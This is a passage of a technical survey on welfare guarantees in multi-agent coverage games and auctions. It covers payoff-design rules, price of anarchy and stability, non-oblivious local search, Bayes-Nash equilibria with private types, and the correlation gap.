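Gairing also gives an example in which f makes no difference. Take a tree of 11 elements, each worth 1. The root has two children, each child has two children of its own, and each of those four has one. Each edge represents an agent that can cover the element at either end, and an eleventh agent can cover only the root. Suppose every edge's agent covers the upper element. The root then has three agents, its two children have two each, the four elements below have one each, and the bottom four have none. An agent that moves down finds one agent fewer there than on the element it left, so it shares with as many agents as before.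 Its payoff stays the same whatever f is, so this is an equilibrium under every rule. It covers 7 of the 11 elements, or 63.6%, although the agents could cover all 11 if those on edges took the lower ends. Larger trees of the same kind bring the ratio down to 1−1/e. To guarantee more than 1−1/e, a designer has to make payoffs depend on more than the number of agents on an element.

### Other welfare functions

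When sensors are only half reliable, a second one on the same spot still adds something. Paccagnan and Marden therefore let an element of weight v contribute v·w(j) to welfare when j agents cover it. If w is concave, rising by smaller and smaller steps, welfare is monotone submodular. Pure coverage has w(j) = 1 for every j ≥ 1.

They find the best rule for a given w with a linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. For any element, let a be the number of agents that cover it only at the equilibrium, b the number that cover it only at the optimum, and x the number that cover it at both. The unknowns are the payoffs f(1), …, f(n) and a number μ. The programme minimises μ subject to f(1) ≥ 1 and

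w(b + x) − μ·w(a + x) + a·f(a + x) − b·f(a + x + 1) ≤ 0

for all combinations of a, b and x that add up to between 1 and n.

The bound follows from multiplying the inequality by v and summing over all elements. The terms with f add up to the total that agents would lose by each switching alone to their optimal actions, which is nonnegative at an equilibrium. Dropping these terms leaves W(O) − μ·W(S) ≤ 0, so the price of anarchy is at least 1/μ. Paccagnan and Marden report that 1/μ is exact for the best rule and that the number of inequalities needed grows only as n².

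The programme for two half-reliable sensors is small enough to solve by hand. If one sensor on an element contributes 1, two contribute 1.5. Let f(2) be the payoff to each sensor when two share an element. With f(1) = 1, the inequalities that matter are μ ≥ 2 − f(2) and μ ≥ (1 + f(2))/1.5. The smallest μ that satisfies both is 1.2, at f(2) = 0.8, which gives a price of anarchy of 83%. Equal sharing gives each sensor 0.75 and guarantees 80%, while marginal-gain payoffs give each 0.5 and guarantee 67%. The best rule gives the two sensors a total of 1.6 for an element that contributes 1.5, so it breaks Vetta's total utility condition.

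Paccagnan and Marden left open whether their bounds extend to coarse correlated equilibria. They do, because the argument above compares every S with the same O, as Roughgarden's proof does. Agents whose average regret tends to zero therefore achieve at least 1−1/e of the optimal coverage on average under Gairing's rule.

Designing payoffs helps much less when returns are increasing, meaning w is convex. No rule then beats equal sharing, which guarantees only n/w(n), or 10% for w(j) = j² and ten agents.

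### A better worst equilibrium makes the best one worse

Marginal-gain payoffs have a price of stability of 1, but Gairing's rule allows the same kind of crowding as equal sharing. Suppose each of ten agents can cover either its own private element worth 1 or a common element worth 15.5. Even when all ten choose the common element, each receives 15.5 × f(10), slightly more than 1, so this is the only equilibrium. The group gets 15.5, or 63% of the 24.5 it would get if nine agents chose their private elements.

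The same happens under any rule where f(n) is above zero and an agent's payoff from an element never rises as more agents choose it. If the common element is worth just over 1/f(n), all n agents choose it and achieve about 1/(1 + (n − 1)·f(n)) of the optimum. Under Gairing's rule (n − 1)·f(n) equals χ, so the best equilibrium in this game achieves no larger a share of the optimum than the worst equilibrium in any other game.

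Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that every distribution rule has this problem. For example, a rule that guarantees 60% at every equilibrium must have χ at most 2/3, so f(2) must be at least 1/3. Two agents who could each earn 1 alone will then both choose a shared element worth just over 3. Together they cover a value of about 3 when they could have covered about 4, which limits the price of stability to 75%. The rule with f(2) = 1/3 and f(j) = 0 for j > 2 achieves both figures if every action covers a single element.

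A payoff rule that guarantees 55% has a price of stability of at most about 85%, and one that guarantees 63% has a price of stability of at most about 68%. A rule that guarantees 1−1/e for groups of every size must give payoffs at least as large as those of Gairing's rule for unlimited n, under which (n − 1)·f(n) tends to 1/(e − 1). The price of stability of any such rule is therefore also 1−1/e.

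Which payoff rule is better depends on how the agents reach an equilibrium. Ramaswamy and colleagues point to learning rules that lead agents to the best equilibrium, and with such a learning rule, agents with marginal-gain payoffs reach optimal coverage. If the agents may stop at any equilibrium, Gairing's payoff rule has the better guarantee. For large groups, equal sharing is no better than marginal-gain payoffs at the worst equilibrium and much worse at the best.

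### Information that removes the trade-off

In games where every action covers a single element, Ramaswamy and colleagues avoid the trade-off by giving each agent one more piece of information.

An agent may be able to take over the element that a second agent covers. The second agent could then take over a third agent's element, and so on, until the last agent in the chain moves to an element that nobody covers. Each agent learns the weight of the heaviest uncovered element that such a chain could reach. It compares this weight with that of the heaviest element on its own menu that no other agent covers. If the element on its own menu weighs at least as much, the agent computes its payoffs by marginal gain. Otherwise it uses Gairing's rule.

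At an optimal joint choice, no chain can lead to anything better than what the agent could cover by itself, because carrying out that chain would raise welfare above the optimum. All the agents therefore use marginal-gain payoffs there, which make the optimum an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy stays at 1−1/e by turning any equilibrium of the mixed rule into an equilibrium of another game that uses only Gairing's rule and whose optimum is at least as good.

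In the running example, suppose again that A is on x and B is on z. A already covers everything of value on B's menu, but B could take over x while A moved to the uncovered y. B therefore uses Gairing's rule, which gives it 1/2 for joining A on x, and it moves there. A can now reach nothing better than y, which is on its own menu, so it switches to marginal-gain payoffs. It then earns nothing on x and moves to y. The ten agents crowded on the common element also spread out, because each has an uncovered private element as good as any other agent's.

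The extra information can come from far away, since a chain may run through the whole group. Ramaswamy and colleagues leave open whether less information would be enough.

### How long it takes to reach an equilibrium

Every distribution rule gives the game a potential function, the sum of v·[f(1) + … + f(j)] over all elements, where j is the number of agents on the element. Agents that take turns making profitable moves therefore always reach an equilibrium. But each move may raise the potential only slightly, so reaching one may take a very large number of moves.

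A theorem of Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, which Paccagnan and Marden apply, identifies menus for which this can't happen. Each menu must consist of all the largest allowed sets of some matroid on the elements. "Any one element from this list" qualifies, and so does "any five items from this list". A menu that offers either one particular element or a pair of others doesn't, because the largest sets of a matroid all have the same size. If there are m elements and no action covers more than r of them, the agents reach an equilibrium after at most n²·m·r best responses. The whole process therefore takes polynomial time if each agent can find its best response in polynomial time.

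For arbitrary menus and weights, Gairing proved that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete under every rule that isn't constant. PLS is a class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, and a fast method for any PLS-complete problem would give one for the whole class. When the weights are whole numbers with a moderate total, Gairing avoids this difficulty by setting f(j) to zero for crowds above a fixed size. Each improving move then gains at least a fixed amount, so the number of moves is at most a constant times the total weight. The guarantee falls to 1−1/e−ε, and a larger cut-off makes ε smaller.

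### Two sets of simulations

Paccagnan and Marden tested the designed payoffs on 100,000 random assignment problems, each with ten vehicles and 11 targets whose values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each vehicle could attack one of two targets and would destroy the one it chose with probability 0.8, independently of the other vehicles. Because each problem had only 1,024 joint choices, Paccagnan and Marden could check them all and find both the optimum and the worst equilibrium.

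The theoretical guarantees were 55.6% for marginal-gain payoffs, 56.8% for equal sharing and 68.8% for the best rule from the linear programme. The last exceeds the roughly 63% that the curvature formula 1 − c/e gives here, which is possible because the formula applies to all monotone submodular functions and the functions here belong to a special class.

No simulated equilibrium fell below its guarantee, and the worst ones were about 15% better than guaranteed. For every welfare ratio up to 95%, fewer problems fell at or below that ratio under the best rule than under either of the others, even though the linear programme optimises only the worst case, not performance on ordinary problems.

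The second set of simulations modelled caching, the problem for which Goemans and colleagues had proposed equal sharing. Paccagnan and Marden placed 100 storage nodes and 1,000 data items at random on a grid of 800 by 800 cells. Each node could store a limited number of items, chosen from those within 200 cells of it. Demand for the item ranked r in popularity was 1/r^α, with α between 0.7 and 0.9, so a few items were far more popular than the rest. Because all items took up the same space, a node could find its best response by sorting the items and taking the most rewarding ones, instead of solving a packing problem.

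The caching test used 100,000 generated instances, in each of which the nodes took turns choosing until none could raise its payoff by changing its choice. The optimum was too hard to compute, so the demand served was divided by the total demand for all items, which can only understate the true ratio. Even so, the worst results were at least 10% better than the guarantees of 50% for equal sharing and 63.2% for Gairing's rule. Gairing's rule also did better than equal sharing on average. The caching test is weaker evidence about worst cases than the vehicle test, because it covered only one equilibrium per instance.

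For α = 0.7, the nodes never needed more than 11 rounds, or 1,100 updates. The theoretical limit for 100 nodes and 1,000 items is 10 million updates times the number of items a node can store.

### The same weights in a planner's algorithm

Three years after Gairing's paper, Filmus and Ward derived nearly the same numbers while designing an algorithm for a planner who controls everyone and improves a joint choice by exchanging one action at a time. If the planner accepts only exchanges that raise welfare, the search can stop at half the optimum, as it does in the running example with A on x and B on z. Filmus and Ward (2012) showed in *The Power of Local Search* that larger exchanges barely help. When the planner chooses n actions, exchanging up to k at once guarantees only (n − 1)/(2n − 1 − k) of the optimum. For 100 actions, exchanging up to ten at a time raises the guarantee from 50% to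 52%.

They solved this by searching with an altered objective that gives extra credit for covering an element more than once. An element of weight 1 counts 1 if one action covers it, about 1.418 if two do and about 1.672 if three do. In the running example, the bad joint choice scores 1. Moving B to x raises the score to 1.418 without changing welfare, and moving A to y then raises it to 2. Covering an element twice is useful because one of the agents can then leave and the element stays covered. With this objective, single exchanges are enough to reach 1−1/e.

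In *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, Filmus and Ward (2012) define the extra credits, which are 1, 0.418, 0.254 and so on, through a random experiment. They draw a probability p between 0 and 1 from the density eᵖ/(e − 1), which favours high values, and keep each action already chosen independently with probability p. The credit for one more action on an element that k others cover is the probability that none of those k actions is kept, E[(1 − p)ᵏ].

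Integrating by parts shows that each credit follows from the one before. If f(j) is the credit for the jth action on an element, then

f(j + 1) = j·f(j) − 1/(e − 1).

This is the same as Gairing's recurrence for an unlimited number of agents, and both sequences start at 1, so they agree at every j. With one action chosen per menu, an exchange is one agent switching actions. The choices at which Filmus and Ward's search can stop are therefore the Nash equilibria under Gairing's rule for unlimited n.

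Gairing's rule for a known n is slightly different. For ten agents, f(10) is 0.0647 instead of 0.0640. For two agents, f(2) is 0.5 instead of 0.418, and the guarantee is 67% instead of 63%.

In the random experiment, each of the three distribution rules pays an agent its expected marginal gain when every other agent turns up with probability p, and the rules differ in how p is distributed. If p is always 1, the payment is the ordinary marginal gain. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected value of (1 − p)ʲ⁻¹ is 1/j, which gives equal sharing. Filmus and Ward's density lies between these two cases.

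Defined this way, the payoffs no longer depend on counting the agents on an element, so they can be used with any monotone submodular welfare function. Filmus and Ward's proof then guarantees at least 1−1/e of the optimal welfare at every equilibrium, or (1 − e^(−c))/c for curvature c. However, each agent must know what the others are doing and estimate its expected gain by sampling, whereas under pure coverage it needs only the number of agents on each element.

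A planner's search can also converge slowly, since reaching an exact stopping point can take exponentially many exchanges. Filmus and Ward therefore start from a greedy solution and accept only exchanges that improve the altered objective by a minimum percentage. For a general function with r agents and n actions in total across their menus, this takes about r⁴n/ε³ evaluations for a guarantee of 1−1/e−ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Removing the ε increases the number of evaluations to about r⁷n². Buchbinder and Feldman later built their faster deterministic method on the same idea. It has a setting ℓ that ranges from 1 to r. Setting ℓ to 1 gives ordinary local search, with its guarantee of 1/2. Setting ℓ to r gives a version of Filmus and Ward's algorithm that replaces sampling with an exponentially long exact calculation.

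## First equilibrium guarantees with private types, 2012 to 2015

Vetta proved that every equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare by comparing each agent's payoff with the payoff it would get if it alone switched to its action in the optimal solution. When types are private, an agent may not know which action that is.

In this version of the running example, x is worth 2, y is worth 1 and z is worth 0. B's road to x is open with probability 1/2, and only B knows whether it is open. If the road is open, A should cover y and leave x to B, for a welfare of 3. If it is blocked, A should cover x, for a welfare of 2. The full-information optimum, the expected welfare when someone who knows every type picks the best joint action, is therefore 2.5. A can't switch to its part of that optimum, because that part depends on B's type, which A doesn't know.

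In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each agent has a strategy, and no agent of any type could raise its expected payoff by taking another action. The expectation is over the other agents' types, given the agent's own, with the others following their strategies. With marginal-gain payoffs, the example has an equilibrium in which A covers x and B covers z every day. A earns 2 on x and would earn only 1 on y, and B would gain nothing by joining A. The welfare is 2, or 80% of the full-information optimum.

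### Drawing imaginary types

Syrgkanis, in *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (2012), and Roughgarden, in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (2014; conference version 2012), independently found a general way around the problem. An agent that doesn't know the others' types can draw imaginary ones from the common prior and play its part of the optimum for the resulting profile. Agents never have to do this in practice, but because they could, each one's expected utility in equilibrium must be at least as high as this strategy would give it.

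In a valid utility game with independent types, let t be the profile of real types, S(t) the joint choice that the equilibrium strategies produce, and O(t) an optimal joint choice for t, in which agent i takes action oᵢ(t). Let W be the expected welfare of the equilibrium and OPT the full-information optimum.

1. Agent i knows its own type tᵢ. It draws imaginary types s₋ᵢ for the others and considers the action oᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ). This action is on its menu, because the imagined profile contains its real type.
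2. At an equilibrium, this alternative can't pay more on average, so

E[vᵢ(S(t))] ≥ E[vᵢ(S₋ᵢ(t) ∪ {oᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)})].

3. The others' real types t₋ᵢ and their imaginary types s₋ᵢ are independent draws from the same distribution, and neither depends on tᵢ. Swapping them leaves the average unchanged, so the right-hand side equals

E[vᵢ(S₋ᵢ(s) ∪ {oᵢ(t)})].

4. After the swap, a single profile t determines every agent's optimal action, and a single independent profile s determines everyone's equilibrium behaviour. The inequality from the proof with known types therefore applies to O(t) and S(s):

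Σ vᵢ(S₋ᵢ(s) ∪ {oᵢ(t)}) ≥ f(O(t)) − f(S(s)).

5. On average, f(O(t)) is OPT. The average of f(S(s)) is W, because s has the same distribution as the real types. By the total utility condition, payoffs sum to at most the welfare, so W ≥ OPT − W, and W is at least half of OPT.

In the example, A goes to y when it imagines that B's road is open, which happens half the time, and to x otherwise. Its guess is wrong on half of all days, but the proof only requires wrong guesses in each direction to be equally likely, so that they cancel when we exchange real and imagined types.

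Step 4 compares actions that belong to different type profiles. For example, B might cover x in O(t), where its road is open, and z in S(s), where the road is blocked. This comparison works in a valid utility game because f is defined, monotone and submodular over the pooled actions of all agents and all types.

For other games, the comparison across types is an extra condition. Roughgarden builds it into his definition of smoothness for games with private types, and Syrgkanis calls it universal smoothness. Syrgkanis also showed that a weaker condition, smoothness for each fixed profile of types, is enough if every type has the same actions and welfare is the sum of the payoffs. After the swap, his proof has to bound the payoffs from equilibrium actions that agents chose for one set of types but value according to another. These payoffs add up to no more than the equilibrium welfare because,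 in equilibrium, no agent gains by acting as if it had a different type. That step doesn't work when types determine menus, because B can't act as if its road were open when it is blocked. Roughgarden knew of no interesting game that satisfied the weaker condition but not the stronger one.

Fujii wrote out the proof for valid utility games in 2025, remarking that he knew of no earlier explicit version. Syrgkanis had already proved the bound for one family of them, effort games, in which each agent divides a limited budget of effort among projects. A project's value rises with the total effort, weighted by ability, with diminishing returns, and contributors share it in proportion to their weighted effort. Abilities and budgets are private, but every Bayes-Nash equilibrium still achieves at least half the optimal welfare under full information.

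The constant 1/2 can't be improved, because known types are the special case in which the prior gives probability 1 to a single profile, and the price of anarchy can be 1/2 in that case. Private but independent types therefore don't lower the worst-case guarantee, even though the benchmark is harder to reach. In the example with the blocked road, A's best fixed action yields 2 out of 2.5, so even fully cooperative agents would fall short of the benchmark.

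*Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) extended the method to proofs in which an agent's alternative action depends on the action it was about to take.

### Learning when types change every round

Bayes-Nash equilibria can be hard to find. Suppose several bidders compete for one item, the highest bidder pays its own bid, and the bidders' values come from different continuous distributions. The equilibrium bids then solve a differential equation that usually has no explicit solution. In *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) asked what happens if agents learn from experience instead. Their motivating example was online advertising, where platforms run millions of small auctions and the participants differ slightly each time.

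In their model, each agent's role has a population with one member for every possible type. In each round, every member picks an action. Nature then independently draws one member from each population, and only those drawn play. Each population can also be viewed as a single agent that keeps a separate learning record for each of its types. B would keep one record for open days and another for blocked days, and should have no regret on either in the long run.

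Each learner needs to observe only its own payoff in each round, because standard learning methods can drive average regret to zero with this feedback alone. It doesn't need to know the prior or the other learners' types or actions.

Hartline and colleagues proved that play then approaches the set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria with probability 1. Such an equilibrium is a distribution over joint strategies in which no agent of any type could gain on average by ignoring its strategy and playing one fixed action whenever it has that type. Strategies can be correlated across agents, since all of them learn from the same history of play. But the joint strategy is independent of the current types, because the learners commit to their actions before nature draws the participants. A joint strategy that keeps recurring is therefore paired with each type profile about as often as that profile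 occurs under the prior.

That independence makes the resampling argument valid. Agent i's alternative is a fixed random choice for each type, so it can't do better than the equilibrium on average, and one can still swap the others' real and imaginary types under any joint strategy. Fujii's proof of the 1/2 bound therefore also covers these equilibria. In a valid utility game with independent types, no-regret learners thus achieve at least half the full-information optimum on average in the long run, without a mediator or communication.

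Hartline and colleagues bound the number of rounds after which average welfare is probably close to its guarantee, provided the learners' regret is already low, but this bound can be very large. It grows with the number of joint strategies and with the square of the number of type profiles. Ten agents with two types and two actions per type have about a million joint strategies and 1,024 type profiles, so these two factors alone multiply to about a trillion. The bound is an upper limit, and learning may be much faster.

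*On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) uses the same reduction to known types to prove faster convergence, and to a stricter kind of equilibrium. It shows that a gradient-based learning method reaches an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the most that any agent could still gain by deviating. The result requires a more demanding smoothness argument, one that guarantees the full optimum, whereas the argument for valid utility games guarantees only half.

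### Selling items separately

The resampling argument first appeared in work on the auctions described earlier, which sell each item separately to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. *Bayesian Combinatorial Auctions* (Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira, 2008) modelled its auction on eBay and assumed that each bidder knows only the distribution of the others' valuations. If valuations are submodular and independent, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium has at least half the expected optimal welfare, the same fraction as with known valuations.

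This guarantee assumes no overbidding, meaning that a bidder's bids on the items in a bundle never total more than the bidder's value for that bundle. Without this assumption, an equilibrium can have zero welfare. Suppose one bidder values an item at 1 and bids 0, while another values it at 0 and bids 1. The second bidder wins and pays nothing, and the first has no reason to raise its bid because it would have to pay 1 to win.

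Christodoulou and colleagues justify this by supposing that, with a tiny probability, the auction gives an item to a random bidder at that bidder's own bid. Bidders who refuse any risk of a loss will then never overbid. If bidders do overbid, the guarantee weakens gradually. *Welfare Guarantees for Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding* (Bhawalkar and Roughgarden, 2011) showed that if bids can be up to γ times their values, the guarantee for submodular bidders becomes 1/(1 + γ). For bids of up to twice the value, this is 1/3.

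For subadditive valuations, the welfare guarantee is weaker when valuations are private. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden proved that with known valuations, every equilibrium in fixed bids has at least half the optimal welfare if nobody overbids. They also gave an example with private valuations in which equilibrium welfare is just below half the optimum.

The example has two bidders and eight items, split into a home group of four for each bidder. A bidder values each item in its own home group independently, at 0.24 with probability 97% and at 0.521 otherwise, and its value for several of these items is the sum. It values any one, two or three items from the other bidder's home group at 1 in total, and all four at 2. If it wins items from both groups, its value is the larger of its values for the two parts. If each bidder won the other's home group, welfare would be 4. But there is an equilibrium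 in which each bids its true values on its own home group and zero on the other, and expected welfare is 1.987.

A bidder values its home group at 0.96 or more and pays nothing for the items, since nobody else bids on them. If it knew that all four items in the other group were cheap, it could buy them at 0.24 each and earn 2 − 0.96 = 1.04. But it doesn't know their prices, and the no-overbidding rule prevents it from bidding enough to be sure of winning all four. If it bids between 0.24 and 0.521 on each, it sometimes misses an item and loses half the value of the group. It then earns at most 0.954 on average, which is less than it earns from its home group, so it stays there.

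For submodular bidders, the alternative bids from the proof with known valuations work well against all possible prices. For subadditive bidders, the alternative bids in that proof depend on the others' bids, which a bidder can't know when valuations are private. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden could therefore guarantee only 1/(2Hₘ) of the optimum for private subadditive valuations, where m is the number of items and Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This is about 18% for eight items and tends to zero as m grows.

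Feldman, Fu, Gravin and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, replaced this with a constant. They proved a guarantee of 1/4 for second-price auctions without overbidding, and 1/2 for first-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids. Together with the eight-item example, this puts the best possible guarantee for second-price auctions between 25% and 49.7%. (Roughgarden cites the second-price result as 1/2, which the example rules out.)

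Their proof adds a second swap. A bidder imagines the others' bids as well as their types, and bids the highest imagined bid on each item it would receive in the imagined optimum. The real and imagined prices have the same distribution, and exchanging them swaps the items the bidder wins with the ones it loses, apart from ties. By subadditivity, these two sets of items are together worth at least as much as the whole bundle, so on average the bidder wins at least half the bundle's value. In a first-price auction, it pays at most the imagined prices. Summed over all bidders, these payments are on average no more than the seller's actual revenue. Since welfare is the bidders' payoffs plus this revenue, it is at least half the optimum.

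First-price auctions have the better guarantee for submodular bidders. Syrgkanis proved that every Bayes-Nash equilibrium has at least 1−1/e of the optimal welfare, with no restriction on bids. The proof considers a bidder who switches to a random bid below its value, with probabilities chosen so that its expected payoff falls by one unit for each unit the price rises. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) gives examples showing that neither 1−1/e for submodular bidders nor 1/2 for subadditive ones can be improved. The examples use known valuations and bidders who randomise, so private valuations don't lower either worst-case guarantee in first-price auctions.

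### Where correlation breaks the swap

All these proofs assume that agents' types are drawn independently. Suppose instead that a storm sometimes blocks the roads for both A and B. If A ignores its own type when it imagines B's, it may pair its own blocked road with an open road for B, a combination that never occurs. The imagined optima then no longer average to the full-information optimum.

A could instead draw B's imaginary type from the prior given its own type. The imagined profiles would then be realistic, and A could still swap B's real and imaginary types. But the draw that determines B's behaviour after the swap would depend on A's type, and the corresponding draw for A's behaviour would depend on B's. Step 4 of the proof requires the same profile s for every agent, and these separate draws generally can't be combined into one.

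The welfare guarantee still holds when agents' types are correlated if the alternative action in the proof depends only on the agent's own type, because the agent then doesn't have to guess the other agents' types. One example is the auction in which search engines sell a ranked list of advertising slots and each advertiser pays the next-highest bid per click. Here the alternative action is to bid half of one's own value per click. If no advertiser bids more than its value, equilibrium welfare is at least 1/4 of the optimum, however the advertisers' values are correlated. Roughgarden reports that a later analysis raised this figure to 0.342.

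When items are auctioned separately, the optimal bundle depends on everyone's valuations, and correlation can cause a much larger loss. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden construct an example with n pairs of bidders. All pairs share a random pool of √n items, and each pair also has its own reserve item. The first bidder in a pair values any non-empty set of items drawn from the pool and the pair's reserve at 1, but can't tell which item is the reserve. The second bidder wants only the reserve item and values it at n^(−1/4).

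With 10,000 pairs, the pool has 100 items and the second bidder bids 0.1 on the reserve item. The first bidder must bid more than 0.1 to win it, but can bid that much on at most ten of its 101 items without overbidding, so it usually bids too little on the reserve item. Equilibrium welfare is at most about 2,100, while giving every first bidder its reserve item would yield at least 10,000. The ratio of equilibrium to optimal welfare tends to zero as n grows, so no constant fraction of the full-information optimum is guaranteed. The same is true of valid utility games with correlated types.

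## The cost of acting on one's own type alone, 2007 to 2025

When types are private, an equilibrium can fall short of the full-information optimum because agents pursue their own payoffs and because they act without knowing one another's types. To isolate the welfare loss from the second cause, suppose the agents care only about welfare and agree on everyone's strategy before any of them learns its type.

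Let A cover either x or y, worth 1 each, and let B's type force it to cover x or y with equal probability. If A knew B's type, it would cover the other element, and welfare would always be 2. Without knowing it, A covers the same element as B half the time, whichever element it picks. Expected welfare is then 1.5, or 3/4 of the full-information optimum. Tossing a coin doesn't help A, because B is equally likely to cover either element whatever the coin shows.

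With full information, A covers x half the time and B covers it the other half, so x is always covered. If A tosses a coin instead, each agent still covers x half the time, but both miss it a quarter of the time, entirely because their choices are now independent.

### The correlation gap

Suppose each action a has a probability pₐ. The multilinear extension F(p) from the continuous method is the expected welfare when the group includes each action independently with its own probability. Let f⁺(p) be the highest expected welfare the group can reach by coordinating its random choices while keeping the same individual probabilities. The correlation gap of f is the lowest value of F(p)/f⁺(p) over all p. For every non-negative monotone submodular function, this gap is at least 1−1/e.

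Vondrák proved this bound in his 2007 doctoral thesis, *Submodularity in Combinatorial Optimization*. *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016) credits it to a 2007 paper he wrote with Calinescu, Chekuri and Pál. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues rediscovered it in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2009) and introduced the name "correlation gap". They considered a planner who knows how likely each customer is to need a service, but not which customers tend to need it together. The gap limits how much the planner can lose by assuming independence, and so indicates whether the correlations are worth learning.

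For a coverage function, the proof compares the two values one element at a time. Take an element u, and let s be the sum of pₐ over the actions that cover u.

1. However the group coordinates, it covers u with probability at most min(1, s), because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances.
2. With independent choices, it covers u with probability 1 − Π(1 − pₐ). Since 1 − p ≤ e^(−p), this is at least 1 − e^(−s).
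3. The curve 1 − e^(−s) rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 − 1/e at s = 1 and bends downwards, so between these points it lies above the straight line (1 − 1/e)s. Beyond s = 1 it keeps rising. Therefore

1 − Π(1 − pₐ) ≥ (1 − 1/e)·min(1, s).

4. Multiplying by the weight of u and summing over all elements gives F(p) on the left and at least (1 − 1/e)·f⁺(p) on the right.

Independent choice loses the most on elements that one action covers on average (s = 1). At s = 1/2, independent choices keep at least 79% of the coverage that coordination could achieve, and at s = 2 at least 86%. The bound is tight. If n actions all cover the same element and each is chosen with probability 1/n, a coordinated group can always cover it, while an independent group covers it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

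Acting independently loses less value when an element still gains from repeated coverage. Suppose a patch of food is worth 1 for each visitor, up to c visitors. *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026) shows that the worst case occurs when the patch gets exactly c visitors on average. The guaranteed fraction is 63% for c = 1, 73% for c = 2 and 87% for c = 10. The couriers with two parcels correspond to c = 2. Their value function is also the rank function of a matroid, which gives the size of the largest allowed subset of any set. *On the Correlation Gap of Matroids* (2022) bounds the gap for all such functions in terms of the sizes of the largest allowed set and the smallest forbidden one. It also shows that giving the actions unequal weights can't make the gap worse.

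### The proof without elements

A general monotone submodular function has no elements to compare, so Vondrák needs another upper limit on what coordination can achieve. He uses

f*(p) = min over S of { f(S) + Σ pₐ [f(S ∪ {a}) − f(S)] }.

Coordinated choices can't do better than this. By submodularity, any set T that the group draws is worth at most f(S) plus the sum of the gains from adding each action in T to S separately. In the average over T, the gain from each action a has weight pₐ.

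Vondrák then builds an independent random set gradually. Each action has a clock that rings at random, on average pₐ times per unit of time, and the action joins the set when its clock first rings. When the set is S, expected welfare rises at rate Σ pₐ [f(S ∪ {a}) − f(S)], which is at least f*(p) − f(S). As in the proof for continuous greedy, the expected gap to f*(p) therefore shrinks at a rate at least equal to its size, so expected welfare at time 1 is at least (1 − 1/e)·f*(p). By then each action has joined with probability 1 − e^(−pₐ), which is at most pₐ, so F(p) is at least as large as that expected welfare.

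Agrawal and colleagues instead split each action into copies with small probabilities, until the best coordinated choice takes one of K disjoint groups of copies, each with probability 1/K. Splitting leaves the coordinated value unchanged and can only lower the independent value, because independent draws may now include two copies of the same action. They rank the groups from most to least valuable and show that the kth group contributes at least (1/K)(1 − 1/K)^(k−1) of its value to the independent choice. If all groups are worth the same, these lower bounds add up to 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴷ of the coordinated value. Unequal values can only raise this share, since the most valuable groups have the largest weights.

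Their result applies to the welfare problem when all K bidders have the same monotone submodular valuation. Suppose the auctioneer gives each item to a bidder chosen uniformly at random. Each bidder then receives each item independently with probability 1/K. In the best division, a randomly chosen bidder's bundle also contains each item with probability 1/K, so the correlation gap applies. The random division therefore achieves at least 1−1/e of the optimal welfare on average, even though the auctioneer never asks bidders for their valuations. The hardness result of Khot and colleagues for identical bidders implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP.

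### When independence costs more

The bound depends on diminishing returns. Suppose it takes ten people to lift a beam and each turns up on half of all days. They can lift it on half of all days if they coordinate, but all ten turn up on only one day in 1,024 if they decide independently.

Subadditivity, a weaker condition, isn't enough either. In one version of an example from Agrawal and colleagues, 10,000 actions are split into 100 groups of 100, and welfare is the largest number of chosen actions from any one group. Each action is chosen with probability 1/100. Choosing one whole group at random gives welfare of 100, while choosing each action independently gives only about 4 on average.

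Independent choices can also lose almost all of the coordinated value when welfare is not monotone. Suppose drone 1 produces a value of 1 if it flies alone, but the value is 0 whenever drone 2 flies. Drone 1 flies with probability 1% and drone 2 with probability 99%. If exactly one of them flies each day, expected welfare is 0.01. If they decide independently, it is 0.0001. *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* uses a similar example to show that the ratio of independent to coordinated welfare can be arbitrarily close to zero. *On Submodular Prophet Inequalities and Correlation Gap* (2021) proves that if no action has a probability above p, independent choices still achieve at least (1 − p)(1 − 1/e) of the coordinated value.

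Requiring only that any two choices be independent may lose less coverage than requiring full independence. Suppose three agents can cover the same element and share the results of two fair coin tosses. A covers the element if the first coin shows heads, B if the second does, and C if the coins match. Any two of these events are independent, but at least one always happens, so the element is always covered. Three fully independent agents, each covering it half the time, would miss it one time in eight.

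For a single element, the best pairwise independent choice always achieves at least 3/4 of the coordinated value. Researchers conjectured the same bound for all monotone submodular functions, but an AI-assisted counterexample with five actions reached only 479/640, or 74.8%. Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, then proved that the 3/4 bound holds for four actions, using an AI-assisted argument and a computer check of 2,745 systems of inequalities. He also constructed coverage functions for which the ratio falls to 1−1/e as the number of actions grows, so in the worst case pairwise independence can lose as much value as full independence.

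### Imitating one's part of the optimum

Fujii used the correlation gap to measure what private types cost a cooperative group. He defined the strategy representability gap as

(expected welfare of the best joint strategy) / (full-information optimum).

For a class of problems, it is the lowest such ratio in the class. In Fujii's illustration, every agent has several menus, one for each type, and one of them is drawn at random. For the numerator, the agents must mark one action on every menu before the draw. For the denominator, they choose after seeing which menus were drawn. The definition doesn't involve payoffs. A shared coin toss unrelated to the types can't improve on the best joint strategy, because it only averages over joint strategies.

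If types are independent, the gap is at least 1−1/e. In the proof, agents again draw imaginary types, but here they all act on these draws simultaneously. As before, the proof pools the actions of all agents and all types.

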